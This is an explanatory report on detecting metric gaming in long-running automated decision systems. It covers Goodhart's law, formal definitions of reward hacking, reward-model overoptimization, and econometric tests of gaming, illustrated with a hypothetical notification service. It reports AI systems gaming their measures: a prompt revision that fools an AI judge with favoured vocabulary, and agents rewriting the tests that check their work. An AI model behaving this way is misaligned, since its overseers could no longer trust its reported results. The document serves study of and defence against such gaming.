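# Detecting Metric Gaming and Measuring Real Improvement in Long-Running Automated Decision Systems

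## How an evaluation loop works and where it can fail

An automated decision system is software that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision without a person approving each one. Such systems rank videos, set prices, screen loan applications and choose which notifications to send to a phone. Many run for years, and their owners keep adjusting them. The outcome the owners care about is usually slow or difficult to measure, so they judge each adjustment by a number they can get within a week. That number can go up even if the outcome doesn't improve, and the owners may have to decide whether to keep an adjustment months before they can tell if it helped.

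### The loop

An evaluation loop is the repeated cycle of measuring a system, judging it and changing it in response. One turn goes like this:

1. The system makes its decisions, often millions of them.
2. Software records what happened next: who clicked, who came back, who complained.
3. An analyst or a script reduces the records to a metric, the quantity that the owners tune the system to raise.
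4. A person or a program looks at the metric and changes the system.
5. The changed system makes the next round of decisions.

The deciding step can have several stages. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* (2025) describes them for one large service. An event, such as a friend's comment, produces a candidate notification. Software drops the candidates that the user's settings rule out, applies integrity checks, scores the rest and decides whether to send each one. Another round of scoring determines whether the notification also goes to the person's phone. The scores are based on predictions, including how likely the person is to click, to open the app, and to turn off push notifications permanently, a negative effect that a count of clicks alone would miss.

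*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how YouTube gave language models most of the work of changing its recommendation system, which engineers used to do. One agent writes changes to the model that ranks videos and scores each change on past data. Another picks the best candidates once a day, tries them on live traffic and collects what the company calls north star metrics, slower measurements meant to reflect long-term satisfaction more closely. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the results at the end. The automated workflow runs on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for the human workflow. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, cost about $20,000 over six months.

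### A running example

A hypothetical service, with invented numbers, automatically decides which notifications to send to its users. Its engineers tune it using a metric, the number of visits each user makes in the following 7 days. The metric stands in for the outcome its owners want, which is that people still use the service 180 days later and are satisfied with it.

The set-up is close to ordinary practice. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and 4 universities. Its "canonical problem" is to predict, from seven days of engagement data, how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily active users after six months. The notification service's problem is slightly harder, because a count of active users doesn't measure whether anyone is satisfied.

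People trust visits as a metric because visits correlate with the outcome. Two quantities correlate when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other (or, for a negative correlation, with low values). People who visit often this week are more likely than others to be satisfied users in six months. But this relationship was observed under the present notifications, and it may not hold after an effort to increase visits. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) gives a classroom example. Students who sit near the front typically get better grades, but if a teacher moves the worst-performing students to the front row, the relationship will probably disappear.

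A metric that correlates with the goal can also mislead the owners when nobody changes their behavior in response to it. Manheim notes that height correlates with basketball skill, but among the very tallest people, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. Selecting strongly on one quantity leaves a group in which that quantity no longer distinguishes good from bad very well.

Optimisation pressure is the effort that the system or the people tuning it put into finding ways to raise the metric. A program that tries 100 notification rules a week and keeps the top scorers applies much more of it than a team that tries three a year. As the number of candidates grows, it becomes more likely that the winner scored well because of the gap between visits and satisfaction. Gaming means raising the metric in ways that do not improve the outcome, whether or not anyone intends it.

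### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, raised this worry in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. He wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." (quoted by Takeda and Ueda, writing on the velocity of money in Japan).

Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, later called Goodhart's law a "jocular footnote", but it was based on a real episode. Around 1970 he had helped to estimate how much money people in Britain would hold at given incomes and interest rates, and the relationship looked quite stable. The Bank of England used that finding as one argument for dropping its direct limits on credit. Banks then competed for deposits by offering better rates, and at the height of the boom some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing it. Broad money, which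 includes such deposits, grew far faster than the estimated relationship predicted, while the relationship for narrow money held up. Goodhart saw a similar pattern in most developed countries, where the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for the measure of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. The British case is not clear evidence for the law, since critics at the time blamed lax monetary policy instead.

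Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, wrote in 1976 that the more officials rely on a social statistic to make public decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second effect is worse because it damages the work itself as well as the number. In one of his examples, officials judged police departments by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, apparently including some he had not committed.

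The best-known version came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Discussing the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was adapting a line Keith Hoskin had published the year before. The complaint is still current in universities. In *When university metrics backfire* (2026), published by the British higher education think tank HEPI, a researcher describes academics and managers who manage publication portfolios and optimise teaching indicators, some simply to survive.

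Strathern's sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's but less accurate. In her version, a measure goes bad as soon as it becomes a target. Goodhart's "will tend to" allows for a metric that stays useful for years or fails gradually. An evaluation loop has to allow for these cases too, because its owners need to find out how far their own metric has degraded.

### What would have happened otherwise

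Suppose the notification service switches everyone to a new rule in December, and weekly visits per user rise from 3.0 to 3.3. The holidays may explain some of the increase. To measure the rule's effect, the owners need to know the counterfactual, which is how often the same people would have visited in the same week under the old rule. If the counterfactual is 3.1 visits, the treatment effect is the difference between 3.3 and 3.1, or 0.2 visits. But nobody can observe the counterfactual, because the same person can't be under both rules in the same week.

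Engineers at Instagram built this idea into the decision itself. As InfoQ (2022), a technology news site, describes their method, the value of a notification to person *i* is

*u*ᵢ = Prᵢ(active | do(send)) − Prᵢ(active | do(drop)),

the probability that the person is active if the system sends the notification, minus the probability if the system drops it. The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to something that an analyst merely observes. For someone who opens the app every morning regardless, *u* is near zero, however reliably that person taps on notifications. To estimate it, the engineers sent or dropped notifications at random and trained a neural network on the results. Meta (2022) reports that choosing notifications this way, instead of by predicted clicks, cut the number sent substantially with no decline in engagement. Many of the clicks that the older model chased had presumably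 come from people who were going to turn up anyway. Engagement is itself a metric, though, so this does not settle how satisfied those people were half a year later.

Random assignment lets chance decide who gets the new version (the treatment group) and who keeps the old one (the control group). With enough people, the two groups are similar on average, even in traits nobody recorded. The control group's result can then serve as an estimate of the counterfactual, which is how the treatment group would have done with the old version.

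Without a randomised test, comparing people who chose a feature with people who did not can get even the direction of its effect wrong. In *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) studied four Twitter features that users could switch off, including algorithmic email and push notifications. For each feature, they compared users who kept it with the one to ten per cent who opted out, then checked the result against a randomised test. In three of the four cases the comparison had the wrong sign, showing a benefit where the randomised test found harm, or the reverse. Users who turn a feature off evidently differ from those who leave it on, and adjusting for recorded differences between them did not correct the error. Large samples did not correct it either, as each study covered millions of people.

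Even randomly assigned groups differ a little by chance, and a confidence interval shows how much chance could affect the estimated effect. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95% of repeated experiments. Suppose the notification service assigns 100,000 users to each rule, and after 180 days 60% of the old-rule group and 58% of the new-rule group are satisfied users. The estimated effect is −2 percentage points, with an interval from −2.4 to −1.6. With only 1,000 users in each group, the same 2-point drop would have an interval from −6.3 to +2.3, and the owners could not tell whether the new rule had done harm or good.

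Real effects are often much smaller than that. In the YouTube work, one change to the training algorithm raised a site-wide metric by 0.06%, with an interval from 0.03% to 0.09%. A change to the network's architecture moved the same metric by −0.02%, with an interval from −0.05% to +0.01%, although it raised the metric by 0.12% on the part of the site where it ran. That site-wide interval includes zero, so it is compatible with a small loss, no effect or a very slight gain. About five of every 100 changes with no effect will produce an interval that excludes zero by luck, which is a problem for a loop that runs 100 experiments a week.

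### Four places where the loop can mislead

The metric can stop tracking the outcome. The notification service might get its extra visits by sending vaguer alerts, which people open only to find out what they are about, and end up with fewer satisfied users. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model in their own system may score better on a poorly defined reward "to the detriment of user satisfaction".

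The measurement may depend on the system it is supposed to check. Suppose the owners add a satisfaction survey but let the notification system control when it appears, and tuning leads the system to show it mostly after pleasant visits. Survey scores will then rise along with the metric, whether or not users are more satisfied overall.

An evaluation may lack a valid comparison. If everyone moved to the new rule in December, no group remains to show what December would have looked like under the old one. This can suit the people in charge. Campbell (1969) observed in *Reforms as experiments* that a lack of "truly comparable comparison bases" gives administrators more control over what gets said about their results.

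The outcome can also arrive after the decision. Sigerson and colleagues say online experiments typically last between 3 days and 3 months, which is too short to capture a 180-day result. A service that changes its rule every week will have made about 25 more changes by then. When Facebook limited notifications to the relevant ones, time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. The workshop's participants mostly thought such reversals were rare, and over-represented in publications because they make better stories. They agreed more readily that the size of an effect changes over time, which can be enough to change a decision. Because the late result isn't available when they decide, their platforms extrapolate from early measurements, known as surrogates.

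## What counts as gaming a metric

A single change can raise a metric partly through real improvement and partly through gaming, which raises the metric without improving the outcome. Suppose a new rule makes the notification service alert people to replies they were waiting for, but also hides the sender's name so that they have to open the app to see who wrote. Visits per user rise by 0.3 a week. If the wanted replies account for 0.1 of that and the hidden names for 0.2, two-thirds of the rise is gaming.

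Gaming is therefore a quantity in the metric's own units, and it can occur without any fall in the outcome. To find that quantity, the owners need to know why the metric rose. Totals showing that visits rose and satisfaction stayed flat aren't enough, because noise, drift and stalled improvement can all produce the same result.

### Noise, drift and stalled improvement

| Why visits rose | Effect on satisfied users | A sign that points to it |
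|---|---|---|
| Noise | None | The rise disappears when the owners repeat the test |
| Drift | Either direction | The control group's visits rise too |
| Real improvement | More of them | The late result confirms it |
| Stalled improvement | Little or none so far | The gain comes through once the owners fix a later step |
| Gaming | None, or fewer of them | Fixing later steps makes no difference |

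Drift is a change in the world or the population that alters what a metric means, without any optimisation. For example, a rival app might close and its users move to the notification service. If these users check every app daily out of habit, visits per user rise and a visit becomes weaker evidence of satisfaction. A comparison with a control group keeps that rise out of the estimated effect.

Stalled improvement is harder to separate from gaming because the change did something useful. Software development is a well-measured example. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of the AI tools they used. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. They used the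 earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI today use it privately. As a check, they ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI.

Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (saved bundles of changes) but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. The drop is steeper when the comparison starts with lines of code, which are written before they are committed. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests (proposals to merge code into a project) by 65%, and releases by 20%.

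The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favor is that people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide what to ship. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort that goes into the next, which means that a surplus of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. In their model, multiplying the work that arrives at a stage by *A* multiplies that stage's output by

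[*θA*^ρ + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/ρ),

where *θ* measures how heavily the stage depends on the arriving work, and an elasticity of 0.25 makes ρ equal to −3. Take *θ* = 0.5 as an illustration. Tripling the arriving code then raises the stage's output by 24%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%.

New apps became more common from mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces that the study covers, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data are not enough to tell which. If people haven't found them, the improvement has stalled, but if the apps are poor, a company that rewarded its staff for the number of apps launched would have a gamed metric. An agent could also game a commit count by splitting the same work into more commits. The count would rise with no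 gain to anyone, and it would look the same as if a real gain were held up at review.

We can distinguish gaming from a real improvement held back by a later step by asking whether people would benefit if that step were fixed. Suppose a notification service starts alerting people promptly to replies they wanted, but the page that opens is so slow that many give up. Visits rise and satisfaction doesn't. The benefit should appear once engineers speed up the page. A faster page wouldn't help people who came only because the alert hid a name.

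### Four ways a metric and an outcome come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often operate together.

The *regressional* mechanism needs nothing more than an imperfect metric and a choice. Treat each notification rule's score as its lasting value plus an unrelated error. The rule with the top score probably has a high value, but it probably also has a large error in its favor. If both parts follow independent normal distributions (bell curves), the expected value of a rule, relative to the average rule, is its score relative to the average multiplied by

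Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If errors vary twice as much as values, a rule that scores 0.3 visits above average has an expected lasting value of only 0.1. It is still the best bet on the list. Part of the error may be sampling luck, which a repeat of the test would expose as noise. The rest is persistent, such as visits out of mere curiosity, and selecting for that part is gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism unavoidable, since any inexact metric leads to it.

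In the *extremal* mechanism, optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which the relationship was observed. The notification service may have data on people who receive between one and five alerts a week, among whom more alerts go with more visits and more satisfaction. Tuning for visits raises the number to 40 a week. Visits in the next seven days may still go up, but people begin to mute the app. This happens either because the engineers fitted a straight line to a curved relationship or because people behave differently beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, compares the regressional mechanism to interpolation and the extremal one to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal one is harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

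The *causal* mechanism operates when someone changes a metric without changing what made it informative. Interest in what the service offers leads people to visit often now and to be satisfied later, so visits predict satisfaction. An alert that hides the sender's name gets people to visit without making them more interested. In the simplest case, someone sets the metric directly, like a teacher who alters grades. The notification service's engineers would do this if they started counting an automatic background refresh as a visit.

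A weaker correlation between a metric and its goal is not proof of gaming. Suppose the service improves its content and nearly everyone becomes more interested, so visits and satisfaction both rise. Users now differ less in interest, so the remaining differences in visits mostly reflect habits and free time, and visits predict satisfaction less well. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher whose training in general test-taking skills weakens the correlation between two tests in the same way, and they note that the overall result is not necessarily worse. They define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship, so the term covers more than gaming.

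The *adversarial* mechanism involves other people who have their own goals. Page owners who want attention may learn that each comment triggers an alert, and split one announcement into six comments. If the company pays its product team a bonus for visits, the team also has a reason to look for ways to increase visits that nobody had thought to rule out. Economists call this kind of incentive problem a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

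### Formal definitions and what they miss

AI researchers usually call gaming *reward hacking*. They study it in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They call the metric the proxy reward, the outcome the true reward, and a rule for making decisions a policy. We will test their definitions on a set of rules for the notification service, using invented results.

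| Rule | Visits per week | Satisfied users after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| Current rule | 3.0 | 60% |
| Wanted replies | 3.1 | 63% |
| Wanted replies and hidden names | 3.3 | 61% |
| Hidden names | 3.2 | 58% |
| Background refreshes counted as visits | 3.4 | 60% |

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a metric could ever lead an optimiser astray. Write *J*₁ for a policy's average result on the metric and *J*₂ for its average result on the outcome. The pair is *hackable* if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

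*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then improves the metric but harms the outcome. Visits and satisfaction are a hackable pair because the hidden-names rule gets more visits than the current rule but leaves fewer people satisfied.

A metric can leave things out and still be safe. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot gets credit for only the attic and bedroom, no choice that raises its credit lowers the owner's benefit. If it gets credit for only the attic, it will rank cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much to the owner. Roughly, the omitted items must together be worth no more than any single item the metric includes.

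This safety disappears when the service has a richer choice of policies. Suppose visits and satisfaction never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then some policy is best on both and some policy is worst on both. The service can mix these two by flipping a weighted coin for each user. Any other policy will match one such mixture on visits and one on satisfaction. If a policy matched the mixture that uses the best policy 40% of the time on visits, but the 60% mixture on satisfaction, the 50% mixture would beat it on visits and lose to it on satisfaction, which contradicts the assumption. So each policy must match the same mixture on both measures, which means the metric ranks all policies exactly as the outcome does. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for any set of policies that leaves room for small adjustments in every direction.

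Nearly every useful metric is hackable, so the definition is of limited use to the owner of a running system. It describes a pair of measures and the options available, and a hackable metric may never be hacked. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues deliberately built flawed proxies and saw hacking in five of nine settings. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that score badly on the metric but greatly improve the outcome, such as Skalse and colleagues' example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. An optimiser is unlikely to find such policies.

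*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines hacking for metrics that people trust because they correlate with the outcome. The correlation *r* must be greater than zero across the situations and actions that a *base policy*, such as the present notification rule, produces. This excludes absurd proxies, such as the outcome with its sign reversed. Hacking has occurred if optimising the metric yields a policy with a worse outcome than the base policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable stand-in for short commutes when cars drive in the ordinary way, but the correlation breaks down once a program optimises speed.

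Only the hidden-names rule counts as hacking by this standard, since 58% is below the current 60%. The combined rule passes at 61%, even though most of its additional visits come from hidden names. Counting background refreshes also passes, because it doesn't change satisfaction. The base policy may already contain the exploit. If the current rule already hides names, any successor that hides them just as often is still compared with the current rule's 60%. Laidlaw and colleagues deliberately accept part of this, since they would not necessarily call a mediocre result hacking. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) shows that the correlation requirement can hold even if the true reward is arbitrarily bad in situations the base policy never reaches.

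*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, September 2026) instead compares successive versions of a system and treats a step as a warning sign if the proxy rises while independently assessed performance falls. A loop can check for this as it runs, but the result depends on how engineers group their changes. If they ship wanted replies first and add hidden names a month later, the criterion flags the second step, which raises visits from 3.1 to 3.3 and lowers satisfaction from 63% to 61%. If they ship both together, satisfaction rises from 60% to 61% and the criterion flags nothing.

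Wahi acknowledges two other gaps: an exploit can be present from the beginning, and it can raise the proxy while quality stays flat. In one production system, an AI judge approved the reasoning in 23.1% of answers before an automatic prompt revision and 80.0% after it, because the revised prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge rated favorably. The system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change, which makes this a clear case of gaming without a fall in performance.

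The size of the gap between the metric and the outcome doesn't reliably measure gaming. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines such a "proxy gap" for each output of a model. Calculating the gap requires putting the metric and the outcome on a common scale. The notification service cannot subtract 58% from 3.2 visits, and if it converts both to scores out of 100, the gap depends on the conversion. Even on a common scale, a metric that overrates every rule by the same amount has a gap but causes no harm, because it still ranks the rules correctly. Wahi suggests reporting how much the gap has changed since the starting version, alongside the two scores.

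Defining gaming by the means used avoids these particular problems. Under this definition, hiding names is gaming whether or not satisfaction falls and whether or not last year's rule also hid them. The definition is harder to apply, though, because the owners have to find out where the additional visits came from, for instance by testing the new rule with the names restored.

### The rise and fall of the outcome

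As optimisation pressure grows, the outcome often rises with the metric at first, peaks, and then falls while the metric keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) produced the standard measurements of this pattern in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models of the GPT-3 generation.

Developers were training language models with a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Measuring true quality at every stage would have required many human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the "gold" standard instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

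They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n*, has the model write *n* answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. To track how far the answers had moved from the original model's, they used *d*, the square root of a statistical distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The gold score *R*, set to zero at the start, followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and
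*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. For best-of-*n* the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back at its starting level at *d* = α/β, so going twice as far as the best point wipes out the whole gain. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, then checked its predictions up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which means a gentler fall.

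These curves also suggest which of the four mechanisms is at work. Gao and colleagues show that if errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected outcome keeps increasing with the metric, though more slowly than the metric suggests. Something else must have caused the fall, and they mostly blame the extremal mechanism. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and go on rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

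The effect of over-optimising a metric also depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that which form applies depends on how common very large discrepancies between metric and goal are, which is described by the tails of their distribution. Long tails favor the strong form. For the notification service, a few rules that produce enormous numbers of worthless visits would be more dangerous than many rules that each mislead a little.

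The 2022 experiment was limited, as its designers acknowledged, because its gold standard was itself a model. The results therefore leave out any mismatch between that model's labels and what people want. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) used a more realistic setup. It trained models on medical questions, with an AI judge marking each answer against a list of criteria. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and the training judge was GPT-4o mini, a cheap one. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of 1,000 difficult health questions, using criteria written by physicians. The stronger judge cost at least 20 times as much, which was too expensive for grading every answer in training.

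Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training judge's score kept climbing, reaching 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In this medical run, the stronger judge's score fell only a few points, to an average of 28.2% over the last 200 steps. In a parallel run on science questions, it fell about 22 points from its peak.

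The stronger judge can also be wrong, so Yang and colleagues rely on the direction of the gap rather than its size. If the stronger judge were always too harsh by the same amount, its scores would be lower throughout, but that wouldn't make them fall while the training judge's scores rose. Errors that changed as the model changed could produce that pattern. Yang and colleagues therefore also examined which criteria the training judge had wrongly credited and how the answers had changed. They found the model drifting toward formulaic text, which makes gaming the likelier explanation.

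The outcome doesn't always rise and then fall. Wahi describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The rise-then-fall case is awkward for owners because the metric looks the same before and after the outcome peaks. If the notification service's visits climb for 20 weeks in a row, its owners can't tell from that whether satisfaction peaked in week 8.

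### Hard cases

Gaming a metric does not require intent. Best-of-*n* simply keeps the candidate that scores highest, so if candidates with hidden names score well, it keeps those. Requiring intent would exclude most of the gaming that automated systems do, and owners would end up arguing about motives instead of looking at visits. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues covers AI agents that rewrite the tests meant to check their work. The test results are worthless whether or not such an agent intends to cheat. Intent does matter after the owners block one way of gaming a metric, because a person who is trying to beat it will look for another.

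A rule that partly games the metric but still helps is harder to classify. The combined rule in the table raises satisfaction to 61%, one point above the current rule, so the owners would be right to prefer it. But they shouldn't stop there, because satisfaction would be 63% without the hidden names. Removing the hidden names lowers visits by 0.2 a week, so a loop that selects rules only by visits will always reject the better rule. Stating the amount of gaming shows this problem, which a label of "gaming" or "not gaming" would hide.

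The people whom a metric judges can game it without any change to the system itself. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective. The page owners who split one announcement into six comments game the notification service in a similar way. From inside the company this looks like drift, because visits rose and no engineer changed anything, but it is gaming because somebody searched for a way to raise the number. A randomised test can also miss it. The six comments trigger alerts under both the new rule and the old one, so visits rise in both groups and the difference between them shows little.

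Whether something is gaming also depends on whose outcome is at stake. If the owners cared only about this quarter's advertising revenue, visits prompted by hidden names would serve their goal, and the same alerts would count as real improvement. Users might reasonably object to that goal, but a better metric would not resolve their objection.

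## Testing whether a metric has stopped tracking the outcome

The notification service's owners can test whether visits still track satisfaction by pairing each user's visits with that user's satisfaction score 180 days later and checking whether the two correlate as they did before tuning began. This requires satisfaction scores that the tuning has not affected.

### The test of Courty and Marschke

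The economists Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke turned this idea into a formal test, which compares the association between a metric and an outcome before and after the metric becomes a target. In the first version, Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, treated a fall in correlation as evidence of gaming. Four years later, Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, drew the weaker conclusion that the metric is distorted, which means that it rewards some actions out of proportion to their value. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, set out two criteria:

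1. If the correlation falls when the metric gains weight in people's rewards, the metric is distorted.
2. If the covariance falls, and overall incentives did not weaken, people are gaming the metric in ways that harm the outcome.

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, in their own units. Dividing it by both standard deviations (the typical distances from the average) gives the correlation. Suppose weekly visits have a standard deviation of 2 across the notification service's users, satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of 10, and the covariance is 12. The correlation is then 12/(2 × 10) = 0.6, and each additional visit is associated with 3 more points of satisfaction on average.

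A new rule draws extra visits, many from some users and few from others, regardless of how often they came before. If the number of extra visits per user has a variance of 5, the variance of total visits per user rises from 4 to 9. If each extra visit changes the user's satisfaction by *b* points, the covariance between visits and satisfaction changes by 5*b*.

| Effect of each extra visit | Covariance | Correlation |
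|---|---|---|
| (Before the new rule) | 12 | 0.60 |
| Adds 3 points | 27 | 0.75 |
| Adds 0.4 points | 14 | 0.46 |
| None | 12 | 0.40 |
| Removes 0.6 points | 9 | 0.30 |

Extra visits that are worth as much as the old ones strengthen the correlation. Extra visits worth only 0.4 points weaken it even though users benefit, so the metric is distorted without being gamed. The covariance falls only if the extra visits do harm.

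The second criterion therefore misses gaming that only inflates the metric, as in the row where extra visits have no effect. In a later book chapter, Courty and Marschke call such inflation "accounting manipulation" and reserve "gaming" for actions that also waste resources or do damage. To catch both, an owner also has to check the correlation and, if it has fallen, find out why.

The condition about incentives rules out another explanation for a fall in the covariance. If a new pay scheme rewarded effort less overall, people might do less useful work. Useful work adds to the covariance when some people do more of it than others, so the covariance could then fall without any gaming.

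### Job training in the United States

Courty and Marschke first ran the test on a federal programme set up by the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) of 1982. More than 620 local centres trained people on low incomes, with wide discretion over whom to admit and what to teach (Courty and Marschke, 2003, in *Making Government Accountable*). The programme aimed to raise trainees' earnings above what they would have earned without it. Measuring that gain was slow and expensive. A randomised evaluation of just 16 centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million.

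The Department of Labor instead used a metric it could collect every year, the share of trainees who had a job on the day the centre closed their case. It set each centre a standard adjusted for the local job market and the kinds of people enrolled. Centres that beat their standard received a modest addition to their budget. They responded to this incentive even though, as Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) explain in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, they could spend the money on later trainees but not on staff bonuses.

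Training centres raised their reported employment rate partly by choosing when to close a case. Under an earlier programme, some had kept people on their books for two or three years after the last contact. JTPA required them to close a case once 90 days had passed without training. Their best strategy was then to close the case at once if the trainee had a job, and otherwise to wait until the trainee found one or the 90 days ran out. Centres did this on average, and it raised their reported rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

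Centres could also manipulate their results by choosing which cases to close before the end of the year. Suppose a centre has a standard of 64% and has closed 200 cases, 130 of them for people with jobs, for a rate of 65%. It also has 20 jobless people who have finished training but whose cases are still open. It can close three of these cases and stay just above 64%, so it has an incentive to hold the other 17 until next year. A centre at 75% can close all 20 and still meet its standard. A centre that has already missed its standard also benefits from closing them all, because they won't count against it next year. Courty and Marschke found this pattern: centres that were far above or far below their standard closed such cases sooner. This timing is unlikely to have helped trainees. The centres that manipulated timing most also had the smallest earnings gains, which suggests that the effort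 took staff time away from training.

In 1990 the department switched to measuring employment and earnings over the three months after a case closed. Courty and Marschke then contacted 16 centres for a survey, and 13 took part. Nine of the eleven administrators who answered the relevant questions said that case managers had begun following trainees until the new measurement date. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothing during this period, and case managers pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month. All the administrators said that contact stopped after that.

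Courty and Marschke applied their test to this switch to see whether the follow-up measures became less closely related to the programme's real goal once centres had a reason to raise them. They found some evidence that they had, which Sloof and van Praag describe as weak support for distortion. The evidence that centres manipulated the closing dates is much stronger, because the centres' behavior makes little sense except as a response to the rules.

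That kind of evidence isn't always available, and officials can misjudge a metric if they rely on what seems plausible. The 1990 reform also dropped a measure of cost per trainee placed in a job because officials believed, apparently correctly, that it discouraged longer courses. But centres then offered more classroom vocational training, which had the smallest earnings gains of the main types, and the programme's effect on earnings fell, according to research by Marschke summarised in Courty and Marschke. The cost measure seems to have led centres to choose more effective training.

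### When owners choose a metric because it correlates well

The Department of Labor imposed its new measures on every centre, but most organisations choose their own metrics, often because a metric has recently correlated well with the outcome. A high correlation is usually partly luck, so it will tend to fall after adoption even if nobody changes their behaviour (regression to the mean).

The effect can be large when there are few data points. Among companies whose profits and share returns have a true correlation of 0.1, about one in six would show a correlation of 0.5 or more over any eight years by chance. If those companies then based bonuses on profit, they should expect a correlation of about 0.1 over the next eight years, and the bonuses would appear to have caused the drop.

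Sloof and van Praag faced this problem when they tested Economic Value Added, a trademarked measure of company profit. It is operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital the company used. They identified 67 companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had adopted it for board members' pay, mostly in the mid-1990s, and calculated a version of it from published accounts. They measured the outcome as the return to shareholders relative to that of other companies.

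They compared these adopters with two sets of companies that had not adopted the measure. One set matched the adopters on industry and size, and the other on how strongly the metric had correlated with returns before adoption. Companies in the second set should show about the same regression to the mean as the adopters, so subtracting their change from the adopters' change should remove that effect. The table gives averages for the eight years before and after adoption.

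| Measure and matching | Adopters | Controls | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, matched on industry and size | 0.30 → 0.07 | 0.01 → 0.10 | −0.32 |
| Correlation, matched on earlier correlation | 0.23 → 0.01 | 0.24 → 0.17 | −0.16 |
| Covariance, matched on industry and size | 1.7 → 0.9 | 1.0 → 4.3 | −4.0 |
| Covariance, matched on earlier correlation | 0.7 → −0.1 | 2.7 → 5.8 | −3.9 |

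In the first row, adopters start with a correlation of 0.30 and similar companies start near zero, which suggests that companies did adopt the metric when it seemed to be working. Matching on the earlier correlation halves the estimated damage. The remaining difference is statistically significant over eight years but not over ten, when it is −0.09. The evidence for distortion is reasonable, but weaker than the first row alone suggests.

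The evidence for gaming is weaker. The adopters' own covariance fell by an amount that chance could easily produce, and most of the difference comes from a sharp rise among the controls. We can call this gaming only if we assume that the adopters' covariance would have risen just as sharply under their old pay schemes. Sloof and van Praag also caution that a distorted metric may still be the best one available.

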